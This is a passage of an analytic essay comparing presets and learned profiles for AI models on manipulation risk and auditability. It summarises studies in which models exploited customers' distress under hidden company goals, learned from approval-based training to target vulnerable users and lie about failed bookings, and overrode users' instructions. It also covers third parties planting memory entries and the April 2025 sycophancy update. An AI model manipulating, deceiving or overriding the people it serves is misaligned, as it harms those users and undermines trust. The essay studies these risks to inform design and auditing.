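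Profiles can also keep people as they are. Gârbacea, who favours personalization, concedes that a system that satisfies someone's current preferences too well may remove the friction that leads her to revise them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts a similar point about defaults based on past choices, according to *Affording Choice*, a review of his book on the subject in The New Rambler. Because such defaults give people more of the same, he thinks active choice is probably better where people benefit from variety. The reviewer answers that designers could build some variety into the default. That might work for breakfast cereal, but for values, the designers would have to make a value judgement about how often the assistant should question the woman's wish to be independent.

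An assistant may also influence people's values without presets or a profile. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that conversations with three commercial models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a more personal focus, although their values did not become detectably more alike. This isn't quite value capture, which requires people to adopt an explicit value unchanged. But a similar shift could lead the woman to think more about her own business and less about her partner's security, whichever design she used.

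### The burden argument for personalized defaults

The arguments so far have treated choosing as a benefit to people, but it also takes effort. In *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, Sunstein (2012) weighs the effort of making decisions against the harm of getting them wrong. The table applies this comparison to assistants.

| Approach | Equivalent in an assistant | Works best when | Main weakness |
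|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal default | Standard behaviour for everyone | The subject is unfamiliar, people would rather not choose, and their needs are similar | It suits people with different needs badly |
| Active choice | A menu that people must answer before they start | The subject is familiar, people want to choose, and their needs differ | It takes time, and people make mistakes on technical questions |
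| Personalized default | A learned profile that people can turn off | Needs differ, the profile is accurate, and people can trust the company | People learn nothing from it, and it requires personal data |

Users can ignore today's menus, so these menus are not active choice in this sense. A user who ignores a menu of seven presets gets an impersonal default. Sunstein suggests choosing such defaults based on what most people would want if they were well informed, while also considering how strong their preferences are. If 55% of users slightly preferred advice without detailed warnings and 45% strongly wanted the warnings, the default should include them.

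The comparison leads to an argument for learned profiles:

1. Choosing takes time and attention, which people need for other things.
2. Respecting people includes respecting a wish not to choose.
3. An accurate personalized default gives a person what she would have chosen, without the effort.
4. If the company is trustworthy and she can easily opt out, a learned profile therefore respects her more than a menu she has to answer.

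Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Sunstein quotes the economist Esther Duflo, who observes that rich people need to take less responsibility for their own lives because so much is taken care of for them. Being spared decisions can be a privilege. In the published version of the argument, *Deciding by Default*, he adds that defaults can promote autonomy by leaving people time for the choices they care about.

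Premise 2 is also plausible. Sunstein calls making people choose when they would rather not "choice-requiring paternalism". The proposed remedy, simplified active choosing, asks people to choose but lets them take a default instead. When a person first asks for advice about a big decision, an assistant could offer its presets next to a button labeled "Use the standard adviser".

The difficulties begin with premise 3. Sunstein notes that a personalized default can be based on a person's own past choices or on those of people like her, identified by characteristics such as age and income. Even an accurate prediction based on similar people can be disrespectful. About 80% of American women change their surnames when they marry, and very few men do. A default that followed those choices would rename wives but not husbands, which Sunstein rejects as discriminatory. Similarly, if the assistant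 gave the woman more cautious advice because other women tended to prefer it, she could reasonably object even if she liked the advice.

She may also not yet know how much risk she is willing to take, so the profile may have nothing to be accurate about. The effort of answering a question such as "How would you manage if you lost half your savings?" might help her find out. Sunstein recognizes that people learn from making choices and not from having a system predict them. He wrote in the 2012 draft that personalized defaults offer "almost all" the advantages of active choice, but changed this to "most (not all)" in the published version.

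A profile that gets style settings right saves the user trouble, and she loses little by not choosing them herself, since few people discover what matters in life by deciding how many emojis they want. It also spares her from repeating facts such as the size of her mortgage. Sunstein compares personalized defaults to couples ordering for each other in restaurants, but a woman who lets her partner order dinner has not asked him to decide whether she should resign from her job. The burden argument is therefore strong for tone and background facts but weak for values that a person is still working out.

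### The number of behaviours and who chooses

The exclusion argument depends on how many behaviours are available, because people with rare outlooks need more options than a short menu has, whether they write those options themselves or a system infers them. The endorsement argument depends on who chooses the behaviour, so it favours a menu, a questionnaire or a typed instruction over a silently inferred profile, however many behaviours each allows. The burden argument also depends mainly on who chooses, although a longer menu makes choosing more work.

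Nguyen's value-capture argument distinguishes two problems, that values come from outside the person and that they have to work for a very large number of people. Allowing more behaviours helps with the second, because an assistant no longer has to treat millions of people alike, but only the user's own participation helps with the first. A learned profile can therefore fit the woman closely and still leave her with values she had no part in shaping.

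Typed instructions do well on endorsement, exclusion and value capture, but they leave all the work to her. She can write the sentence about her parents in a few seconds, but only if she realizes beforehand that the assistant might otherwise treat the money as something to cut.

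## Which approach is harder to use for manipulation

The company behind an assistant may have interests that conflict with the user's, a possibility that the arguments about respect mostly set aside. Suppose the company earns a commission on business loans, and the woman who is thinking of resigning would need one. It could use presets to tilt the advice that everyone on "bold" receives, whereas a learned profile would let it recommend the loan to her on the evening when she is most likely to say yes.

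### What counts as manipulation, and where it comes from

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving her reasons to weigh. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar definition and contrasts manipulation with persuasion that argues from the merits of the options. An assistant that tells the woman what a loan costs and how many months of salary it would replace is persuading her. If it tells her to sign tonight because she can't face another Monday with her manager, it is manipulating her by exploiting her distress.

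Attempts at manipulation can fail, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change (efficacy). Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 10,101 people in which propensity did not reliably predict efficacy.

Under this definition, manipulation doesn't have to be intentional, so it can come from a training process as well as from a company or an outsider. The company can be any business that puts another firm's model on its website and writes the system prompt. An outsider can tamper with what the assistant has stored about a user. A training process that rewards approval can teach a model to exploit people's weaknesses because doing so earns good ratings. Most of the harm comes through the assistant's values, since manipulation changes what it recommends,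 but a warm or flattering style can make users more likely to accept the recommendation.

### How much personal information adds to persuasion

The main fear about learned profiles is that an assistant can use what it knows about a person to choose the arguments most likely to persuade her. Two well-known experiments seem to have produced conflicting results on how much such tailoring increases persuasion.

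In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate American political and social issues for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%) against GPT-4 with this information than against a person without it.

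That comparison both replaces a person with GPT-4 and gives GPT-4 the facts. Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of personal information. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, but they had made a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) puts the increase in odds at 49%, with an interval from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The experiment is therefore compatible with either a large benefit from personal information or none.

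Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that personalization had a clear but very small effect on persuasion. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalized the arguments by putting the participant's opinion and reasons in the prompt, training models on personalized conversations, or using a reward model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, about 19 times as much.

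The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 81% is large partly because the baseline was a human debater, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared each personalized AI with a non-personalized one. Salvi and colleagues also had only 150 debates for each type of opponent, too few to measure a small difference. The format may matter too, because GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage of a fixed debate, while the British conversations were open and averaged seven turns. A model without a profile could learn a good deal about someone in that time, leaving less for the profile to add.

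Hackenburg and colleagues found that other methods worked much better than personalization. Extra training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting increased it by up to 27%. The best prompt was an instruction to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A company could apply all of these methods to a default or a preset, so presets don't protect against the strongest ones tested.

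Personalization can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and messages personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse than either correctly personalized or generic ones. A manipulator with an inaccurate profile of someone might therefore do better with a generic message.

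The political experiments may understate how much a profile could help an assistant persuade someone when giving personal advice. The arguments for space exploration are much the same for everyone, but the arguments for resigning depend on the woman's savings, her manager and her business plan. An assistant that knows these things can use them to give her better reasons or to manipulate her more effectively.

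### Agreement, trust and changes of opinion

An assistant could also use a profile to agree with its user. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) tested this with 1,000 people in Britain, who each discussed a topic such as higher taxes on the rich with a version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers told the model which side to take and whether to sound extroverted or introverted, so the experiment separates the effect of a value from the effect of a style.

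Agreement on values had a much stronger effect than a matching style. People saw an assistant that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. A matching personality did not help, and introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extroverts did.

Yet people changed their opinions more when the assistant disagreed with them. Eder and colleagues note that only 3% of participants started at the end of the scale, so most had room to move further in the direction they already leaned. Part of the result could still be regression to the mean. Someone who gives an extreme answer once tends to give a milder one the next time, which looks like movement towards an assistant that disagrees with them.

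*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found a similar result in spoken conversations between 616 people and GPT-4o. The model was sycophantic almost every time, and its sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but not how far their opinions moved.

An agreeable assistant may therefore be good at winning someone's trust but bad at changing her politics. The woman might later trust the assistant when it recommends a lender. Eder and colleagues did not test whether trust carries over like this. If it does, the risk applies to both designs, because a company could win her trust either by inferring her politics or by offering a preset that shares them.

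### Five days with a personalized adviser

These experiments lasted minutes, while a learned profile builds up over months. In a longer Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days in a row asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. One group's chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions, another group's received summaries of them, and a third group's received a description based on a long questionnaire about the participant's life and personality. The personalization could affect the substance of the advice as well as its tone.

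People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but neither kind of personalization detectably changed this. Nor did either kind make people regret what they had shared or find the chatbot creepier.

At the end, participants had to list unusual uses for a paperclip and were promised 10 cents per valid idea. An AI assistant offered everyone the same 20 suggestions. Ten were plausible, such as marking a page in a book, and ten were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. On average, the memory group accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the group without personalization, and the questionnaire group accepted 0.17 more. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and the margins of error make an effect much above half a suggestion unlikely.

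The memory group accepted about 0.48 more of the plausible suggestions (*p* = 0.027). Akbulut and colleagues did not correct this exploratory analysis for multiple comparisons. Correcting only for the two comparisons on plausible suggestions would raise *p* to 0.054. The questionnaire group's increase was smaller and not significant.

Accepting plausible suggestions was also sensible, since participants expected to be paid for them. But a company that wanted to sell the woman a loan would recommend something reasonable that also earned it a commission, rather than something absurd. The exploratory result is therefore closer to the real danger than the main test, although it is much weaker evidence.

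Personalization initially made people less receptive to advice. After the first session, both personalized groups reported following the chatbot's advice less than the group without personalization, by roughly 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot presumptuous if it seems to know them when they have just met. That can't fully explain the result, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers mention another possible cause, which is that this chatbot already had different instructions on how to personalize answers from the one in the group without personalization. Willingness to follow advice then rose in all groups, fastest in the questionnaire group.

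Two other findings are relevant to manipulation over a longer period. The amount of personal information in people's messages grew faster in the memory group, although these people did not describe their conversations as more intimate. If this exploratory result holds, memory helps an assistant collect the information that a manipulator would need. People in the memory group and the group without personalization became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while people in the questionnaire group did not. Friends might be the first to notice that an assistant is pushing someone towards a bad loan, so people who stop consulting them would lose a safeguard.

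The chatbot in this trial had no hidden goal, and the researchers told it not to guess at anything participants hadn't stated. The trial is therefore good evidence that five days of ordinary personalization don't make people gullible, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a company deliberately uses a profile against its customers.

### Companies with a hidden goal

A company may not need a profile to find a person's weak point, because people often reveal it in the question. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 15 models and 540 everyday decisions. They asked each model up to 20 times which of two options it would recommend, and kept the cases where its answers clearly favored one. They then wrote a system prompt for a fictional company that told the model to get the customer to choose the other option. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked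 whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model had always recommended the refund, but after the company's instruction was added, it recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

To check whether models were targeting weakness, the researchers sent each message in two versions, one with a sentence such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and one with its opposite. They measured how much the hidden goal increased exploitation of that sentence in each version, then subtracted one increase from the other. In the nine open models, the hidden goal increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more when the message mentioned money trouble than when it said the opposite. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. Admitting ignorance of the subject had the reverse effect, and having nobody to talk to made no difference.

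Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed the option in no more than 2.1% of replies under any version of the instructions. Whether a model goes along with a hidden goal therefore depends heavily on how its developer trained it. None of the models had a learned profile, so using a preset instead would not have protected these customers.

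The customers might not notice that they are being manipulated. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet people still rated the advisers as helpful.

Hidden goals are much less effective when the subject rarely comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. In another group, a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued about the policy moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

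The stealth version seems to have failed mostly because it had too few opportunities to mention basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the people assigned to the stealth version never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. If those people were unaffected, the average effect on the rest was still only about 0.06 standard deviations. A few passing remarks apparently do much less than a whole conversation on the subject.

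This is reassuring about a company that wants to tilt everyone's politics through a default, but less so about an assistant that gives advice. The woman herself brings up resigning, gives the details and asks what to do, so the assistant has the opportunity to influence her that the political chatbot lacked.

### Planted memories and ignored instructions

Microsoft (2026) reports that third parties have also tried to plant entries that favour them in assistants' memories. A preset doesn't have this weakness, because its text belongs to the company and nothing in a user's conversations or memory changes it. If the woman's assistant kept recommending one lender because of a planted entry, she would probably assume that it had compared several. A complete list of entries would let her find the cause, but a summary that leaves out details might not.

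An assistant's memory can also work against its user even if nobody has tampered with it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied what happens when an assistant gives more weight to its picture of a user than to her current instruction. In an experiment with 360 people, some received a letter asking for a suspension when the instruction had been to cancel. Three quarters of them sent it, including 11 people who said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction instead, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent did what they had asked.

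The woman might similarly ask the assistant for a resignation letter and get a polite request for unpaid leave instead, because it had months of her doubts on record. Nobody would have planned this, but it would still bypass her decision if she sent the letter without reading it closely. A preset contains no such history, although a long conversation can have the same effect.

### Training that rewards approval

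In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how manipulation could arise without any plan. They had a small model, which its maker had already trained to be safe, talk to simulated users who rated its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained it towards the answers users liked and repeated the process several times.

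In one set of conversations, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful wishes, such as using drugs or stealing. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while still giving everyone else good advice. It could identify them even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

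On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as it had before training, so these tests did not reveal the problem. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations sometimes helped but could also make the manipulation subtler. With filtering, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings learned to talk people out of booking instead.

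Williams and colleagues also explain that a model usually knows nothing about the paid workers who rate its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on most of them, but when users rate their own conversations, it can learn which trick works on which person. A learned profile makes this easier by supplying the same clues about the user in every conversation.

Presets remove only some of those clues. The model in this experiment was the same for everyone, and it behaved differently because the text it was given differed. A user who describes herself in her first message provides similar clues, and her choice of preset is also a clue. If people who crave approval tend to pick an "encouraging" preset, a company that trained that preset on their ratings could teach it flattery that works especially well on them.

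Because the experiment used simulated users and models that are now old, it shows that targeting can happen but not how often. Later events confirmed part of the warning. Relying on user approval made a commercial assistant worse in April 2025, and training on ratings made the models in PRISM-X more sycophantic. Both cases involved general flattery rather than the targeting of a few people.

### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

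On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The update changed the model's values as well as its style, since a user angry with her manager could have got different advice. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

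OpenAI's checks did not stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the offline tests missed the problem, and that the company had asked its testers to look at tone and style but had not mentioned sycophancy to them. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but users in a trial comparison liked it, so OpenAI released the update.

Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by the next day and that paying users were due to get it within hours. OpenAI said it was exploring new ways to support personalization.

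People noticed quickly, probably because the change was crude and reached everyone at once. The same was true the following month, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, an episode Velez and colleagues describe. With a learned profile, the woman would have had only her own answers to go by. Those can reveal very little, as shown by the people who liked the new GPT-4o in the trial comparison.

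### Wide reach against quick detection

A fault in a shared default reaches far more people than targeted manipulation does, but it may also end much sooner. A bad update that reaches every user for three days causes as much exposure as manipulation that reaches 2% of users for 150 days. By this measure, targeted manipulation on that scale becomes the larger problem if it goes unnoticed for more than about five months.

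Harm depends on who is exposed as well as how many. Many people who received the sycophantic update probably found it merely annoying, whereas a model that targets the susceptible 2% reaches the people it can hurt. Targeting could therefore do more damage well before the five months are up. But even three days of the sycophantic update could harm someone in a crisis, and a rollback doesn't reverse decisions people have already made, such as resigning from a job.

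How quickly a change is detected also depends on how obvious it is. If the default recommended one lender slightly more often than the lender's merits justified, every user could still get a reasonable answer and have no reason to complain. Customers were also satisfied with the GPT-4o advisers that had a hidden objective. A subtle bias is easier to find in a shared preset because anyone can ask it the same questions, but someone still has to test for it. Finding a bias that affects only certain people takes much more sampling.

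### Which threats each design reduces

The table compares a preset that works without memory with a learned profile that the system infers.

| Threat | Preset without memory | Learned profile |
|---|---|---|
| The company tilts everyone's advice | Remains, but outsiders can test for it | Remains, and is harder to separate from ordinary personalization |
| The company exploits a weakness the user has just mentioned | Remains | Remains |
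| The company exploits a weakness from earlier conversations | Largely removed | Added |
| The company steers people through the choice of options | Added, through decoys and defaults | Mostly avoided, although the profile may be on by default |
| Outsiders plant entries in the memory | Removed | Added |
| Training on approval produces general flattery | Remains | Remains |
| Training on approval produces targeting | Reduced, because there are fewer clues | Increased, because there are more clues |

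Presets are harder to use for manipulation, mainly because they store nothing about the user. The evidence that profiles make manipulation much more effective is still weak, since personal information added little to political persuasion and five days of memory did not make people gullible. The stronger objections to profiles are that they would make manipulation harder to notice and that they give outsiders something to tamper with. Several serious threats exist under either design, including a hidden goal in the system prompt and a reward for flattery.

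An assistant can also use a profile to protect its user, for example by reminding the woman of her savings rule on the night of a quarrel. She could get the same reminder by typing an instruction. She could also instruct the assistant to compare at least three lenders whenever it recommends a loan, though a system prompt with a hidden goal might override that instruction.

The advantages of presets disappear if the product also keeps a profile. ChatGPT still remembers information about users who select the Candid preset unless they turn memory off, so OpenAI can bias the preset for everyone and also use what it knows about each person.

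## Which approach can be audited

An audit is a systematic check of whether a system behaves as it should, carried out by people who are free to report bad results. The woman who is thinking of resigning may never notice that her assistant favours one lender, but an auditor who asked it the same question a thousand times could. Auditors have to know which behaviours the system can produce, reproduce the ones they want to examine, and have a standard to judge them by.

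Presets are, in principle, easier to audit. The menu lists the behaviours, anyone can select "cautious" and question it, and the preset's description gives at least a rough standard for judging the answers. An auditor could check, for instance, whether "cautious" warns everyone who has less than a year's savings. A learned profile exists only in one person's account, so outsiders can't access it. The standard is also unclear, because a profile is supposed to make the assistant treat people differently. If one user gets bolder advice than another, the cause could be an error, a sales tactic or a good judgement about their circumstances.

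Even a preset's answers can be hard to reproduce. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) retested about 2,200 wrong answers from two models that answer questions about pictures. Although the models always chose the most likely next word, which should produce the same answer every time, about 10% of the failures did not recur. Consumer assistants usually choose words partly at random, so auditors have to ask each question more than once.

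The same preset can also run on different models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) report that in October, Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-6 Sol and people on the free plan got GPT-6 Luna, so a subscriber and a free user who had both picked Candid were using different models. Since August, ChatGPT has also taken more account of the user's local time, so the answer to a time-sensitive question can change between morning and night. An auditor has to record the model and the user's local time along with the name of the preset.

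### How many tests a menu needs

If an auditor asks a preset 300 questions and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, the chance of passing all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The result holds only for the kind of question in the test. A preset that passes 300 questions about jobs may still give bad advice about medicine.

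Testing ChatGPT's seven base styles this way takes 2,100 questions, and testing all 567 combinations of base style and characteristics takes 170,100. These are all style settings, but the number of combinations would multiply in the same way for value settings.

Asking 300 questions per configuration is too few for an auditor to be confident about all 567 configurations at once. If every configuration failed exactly 1% of the time, about 28 would still pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all of them, the auditor would need about 930 questions for each, or about 527,000 in total.

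Both totals are feasible, since Wan and Wang collected 2.6 million answers from four models. Software could mark those answers because the questions had known solutions, but a question such as whether someone should resign has no answer key. If another model did the marking, its own values would affect the results. In an audit of value settings, judging the answers is therefore likely to be harder than collecting them.

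An audit also has to cover long conversations, because a preset's effect may fade as a chat goes on. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a test for this drift. The researchers wrote 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, on entertainment, finance, mental health and medicine. They replayed the scripts to three models under a default, a sarcastic and a cold persona, which produced 90,000 answers. This is a good method because differences between the personas can't come from what the user wrote. Running the same test on all 567 ChatGPT configurations would take 5.67 million answers from a single model.

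A test that looks for zero failures also works only for behaviour that should never happen, such as inventing an interest rate. Recommending a particular lender isn't wrong in itself, so an auditor has to measure how often it happens. If an assistant recommended that lender in 50% of its answers before an update and 55% afterwards, the auditor would need roughly 1,600 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

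Nobody can list every possible typed instruction or memory. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word instructions, although most are nonsense. An auditor can only sample the possibilities, and has to decide which ones real users are likely to write.

### Covering every pair of settings

Software engineers have long used combinatorial testing to avoid testing every combination of settings. They assume that most faults come from one setting or a few acting together, so they test every combination of, say, two settings without trying to cover all the larger ones. The list of tests is called a covering array.

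Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give an example with two operating systems, two makes of processor and two internet protocols, which make eight combinations. Four tests are enough to cover every pair of settings: Windows with Intel and IPv4, Windows with AMD and IPv6, Linux with Intel and IPv6, and Linux with AMD and IPv4. If a program crashes whenever it runs on Linux with an AMD processor, the fourth test will reveal it.

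To test every pair of settings in ChatGPT's menu, an auditor needs at least 21 configurations, because each of the seven base styles has to appear with each of the three levels of warmth. If chosen carefully, the same 21 also cover every other pair. That reduces the audit to 6,300 questions, less than 4% of a full audit. The table shows how the work grows when the auditor covers larger combinations.

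| What the audit covers | Configurations | Questions, at 300 each |
|---|---|---|
| Base styles only, with the characteristics at Default | 7 | 2,100 |
| Every combination of two settings | 21 | 6,300 |
| Every combination of three settings | 63 | 18,900 |
| Every combination of four settings | 189 | 56,700 |
| Every combination of all five settings | 567 | 170,100 |

Much of the evidence for this shortcut comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarizes studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two factors caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures required three or more. In a web server that Kuhn and colleagues describe, about 40% of failures depended on a single factor, such as a file name that was too long. Another 30% depended on two factors, and almost 90% depended on three or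 fewer. NIST (2016) reported that no failure known to its researchers had involved more than six factors.

Testing every pair of settings would have missed up to three in ten of the web server's failures, and NIST advises testers who want strong assurance to cover combinations of four to six factors. Because ChatGPT's menu has only five settings, covering every combination of four still requires 189 configurations, a third of the total. The saving over testing every configuration is much larger for products with dozens of settings.

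### Why language models may not follow the rule

A fault in ordinary software often lies in a branch of code that runs only when a few conditions hold. NIST gives the example of a fault that appears when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. A language model with a preset in its prompt has no branch for the Cynical preset or the fewer-emojis setting, so any instruction in the prompt can shift any answer a little. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that earlier combinatorial methods for deep learning aimed to cover combinations, not to predict how they would interact.

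The experiment by Wan and Wang suggests that covering pairs may work less well for such models. They took 1,500 questions about pictures and altered the picture, for example by blurring it, or the wording, for example by adding typing errors. They used five kinds of change to the picture and five to the wording, each at four strengths, which made 400 combinations per question. Two models from the Qwen family had answered some questions correctly in their original form and under each change alone. The models got 29% and 26% of these questions wrong under at least one combination.

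Testing a covering array of 25 combinations found only 53% to 57% of the affected questions. With the same number of tests, trying the strongest changes first found 65% to 68%. Ordering the tests based on other models' failures found about 80%.

These were damaged inputs to fairly small models, not settings, so the percentages may not apply to Candid or Cynical. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, so a person who stayed with one combination would rarely have met a failure. But a model can evidently pass every test of a single change and still fail when changes combine. An auditor who tests warmth and Cynical separately could miss a problem that appears only when a user has both. The better results from using other models' failures suggest that auditors should begin each new audit with the combinations that caused trouble in earlier models.

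### Finding the users a profile harms

Suppose learned profiles lead to manipulative answers for 2% of users, the share that a model learned to target in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. An auditor who picks profiles at random would need 149 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one affected user, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%. If the problem affected one user in a thousand, the auditor would need 2,995 profiles. Measuring a 2% rate to within one percentage point would take about 750 profiles.

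The auditor can include an affected user in her sample and still miss the manipulation. If affected users get a manipulative answer to only one question in ten, she could have a 95% chance of noticing the problem by asking 29 questions with each of 156 profiles, or 4,524 in total. Asking one question with each of 1,497 profiles would give her the same chance with about a third as many questions, but she would need almost ten times as many people's profiles, which are much harder to get than answers.

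An auditor can use simulated accounts instead of real people's data. The auditor opens the accounts, holds scripted conversations until the assistant has built a profile of each invented user, and then asks the same questions from every account. For example, two invented women could have the same savings and business plan, but only one complains about her manager. If the assistant repeatedly urges only the woman who complains to take a loan tonight, the auditor has good evidence that her complaints trigger the bad advice.

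Covering arrays help here too. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a user make more than a million combinations, but eight invented accounts can cover every combination of answers to any two of them. Those accounts could reveal a bias that depends on one or two of the chosen facts, but they would miss a bias triggered by anything else. A random sample of real profiles doesn't require the auditor to guess which facts matter. Invented histories may also be tidier than real ones, and GPT-4o imitated the participants in PRISM-X poorly, which is a reason to doubt that simulated users behave like the people they represent.

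Real users can instead donate copies of their chats and memories. But donors can't consent to the loss of privacy for everyone involved, because the woman's chats also describe her manager, her partner and her parents. Removing the details that identify these people may also remove the facts that triggered a bad answer. Volunteers also aren't a random sample. If affected users were half as likely to volunteer as everyone else, the auditor would need nearly 300 donors instead of 149.

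A less intrusive method is to have volunteers put the auditor's questions to their own assistants and share only the answers. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's temporary chats have been able to run with or without a user's memories and custom instructions since August 2026, and neither kind creates new memories. The woman could ask about resigning several times in each and compare the advice. This isn't perfectly private, because a personalized answer can repeat facts from the profile, as when ChatGPT mentioned a traveller's dislike of cramped seating.

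The company can sample profiles at random without sharing them, but outsiders then have to trust its account of what it found. The company also needs to know how to group the users. OpenAI got its first lead on the goblins when it saw that they were concentrated among users of the Nerdy preset, which was visible because presets had already sorted the traffic into a few named groups. If the cause had been some feature of people's profiles, the investigators would have had to guess which feature to compare.

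However, testing every preset on the current menu would not have been enough. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy preset with GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the preset. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. A company that retires a faulty preset therefore still has to test later models for the behavior the preset caused.

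### Whether a label predicts behaviour

A company can easily list its presets without making clear what each one does. Neumann and colleagues see promise in preset modes but observe that companies tell users little in advance about what each mode changes, or how. For example, someone who picks "cautious" might expect warnings about money but get an assistant that refuses to discuss medicine.

Even a fuller description of a preset may not help much with auditing it. OpenAI describes the Professional style as formal, with "polished, precise phrasing", yet its sample Professional answer about how to spend a rainy day begins "Curl up mode is absolutely allowed here", and another, about training a raccoon, refers to "a furry little Serena Williams". OpenAI calls the Default style "clear and neutral", but the sample Default answer to a request for a space game includes the phrase "one-file space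 romp". These mismatches are harmless and come from a handful of examples, but OpenAI presumably chose those examples to show what each preset is like.

An auditor could measure legibility by showing people the seven descriptions and an unlabelled answer, then asking which preset produced it. Random guesses would be right one time in seven. For a value preset, people should have to predict what it would recommend, such as whether "cautious" would advise the woman to resign with eight months of savings. The same test would work for a learned profile if people saw its summary, but the result would apply to only one person.

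Publishing the text of each preset would help, but it wouldn't replace testing. Neumann and colleagues explain that models don't reliably follow their system prompts, especially in long conversations, and that people disagree about what words such as "fair" and "neutral" mean. They conclude that auditors have to test what a prompt does rather than rely on its vocabulary. Most companies don't publish the text. Of the 1,309 system prompts the researchers collected, only 32 came from official channels, and the rest came from public collections that included prompts people had extracted from closed products.

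A preset's safety can depend on how it is implemented as well as how it is worded. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared personas set through a system prompt with the same personas set by steering the model's activations. Two of them were still considerably more dangerous under steering when the methods were matched for how strongly they expressed the persona on harmless prompts. A company that switched a preset from one method to the other could keep the label and description but would need a new audit.

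Updates cause the same problem more often. OpenAI introduced Candid in November 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.1, and has since replaced the underlying model several times. An audit from that month would describe a combination of preset and model that most users can no longer get. Prompts can change even faster. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI edited the instructions for its chatbot Grok several times within a week in July 2025, adding and removing lines about politically incorrect claims and independence from Elon Musk's views. They could reconstruct the changes because xAI publishes these instructions with a record of each edit.

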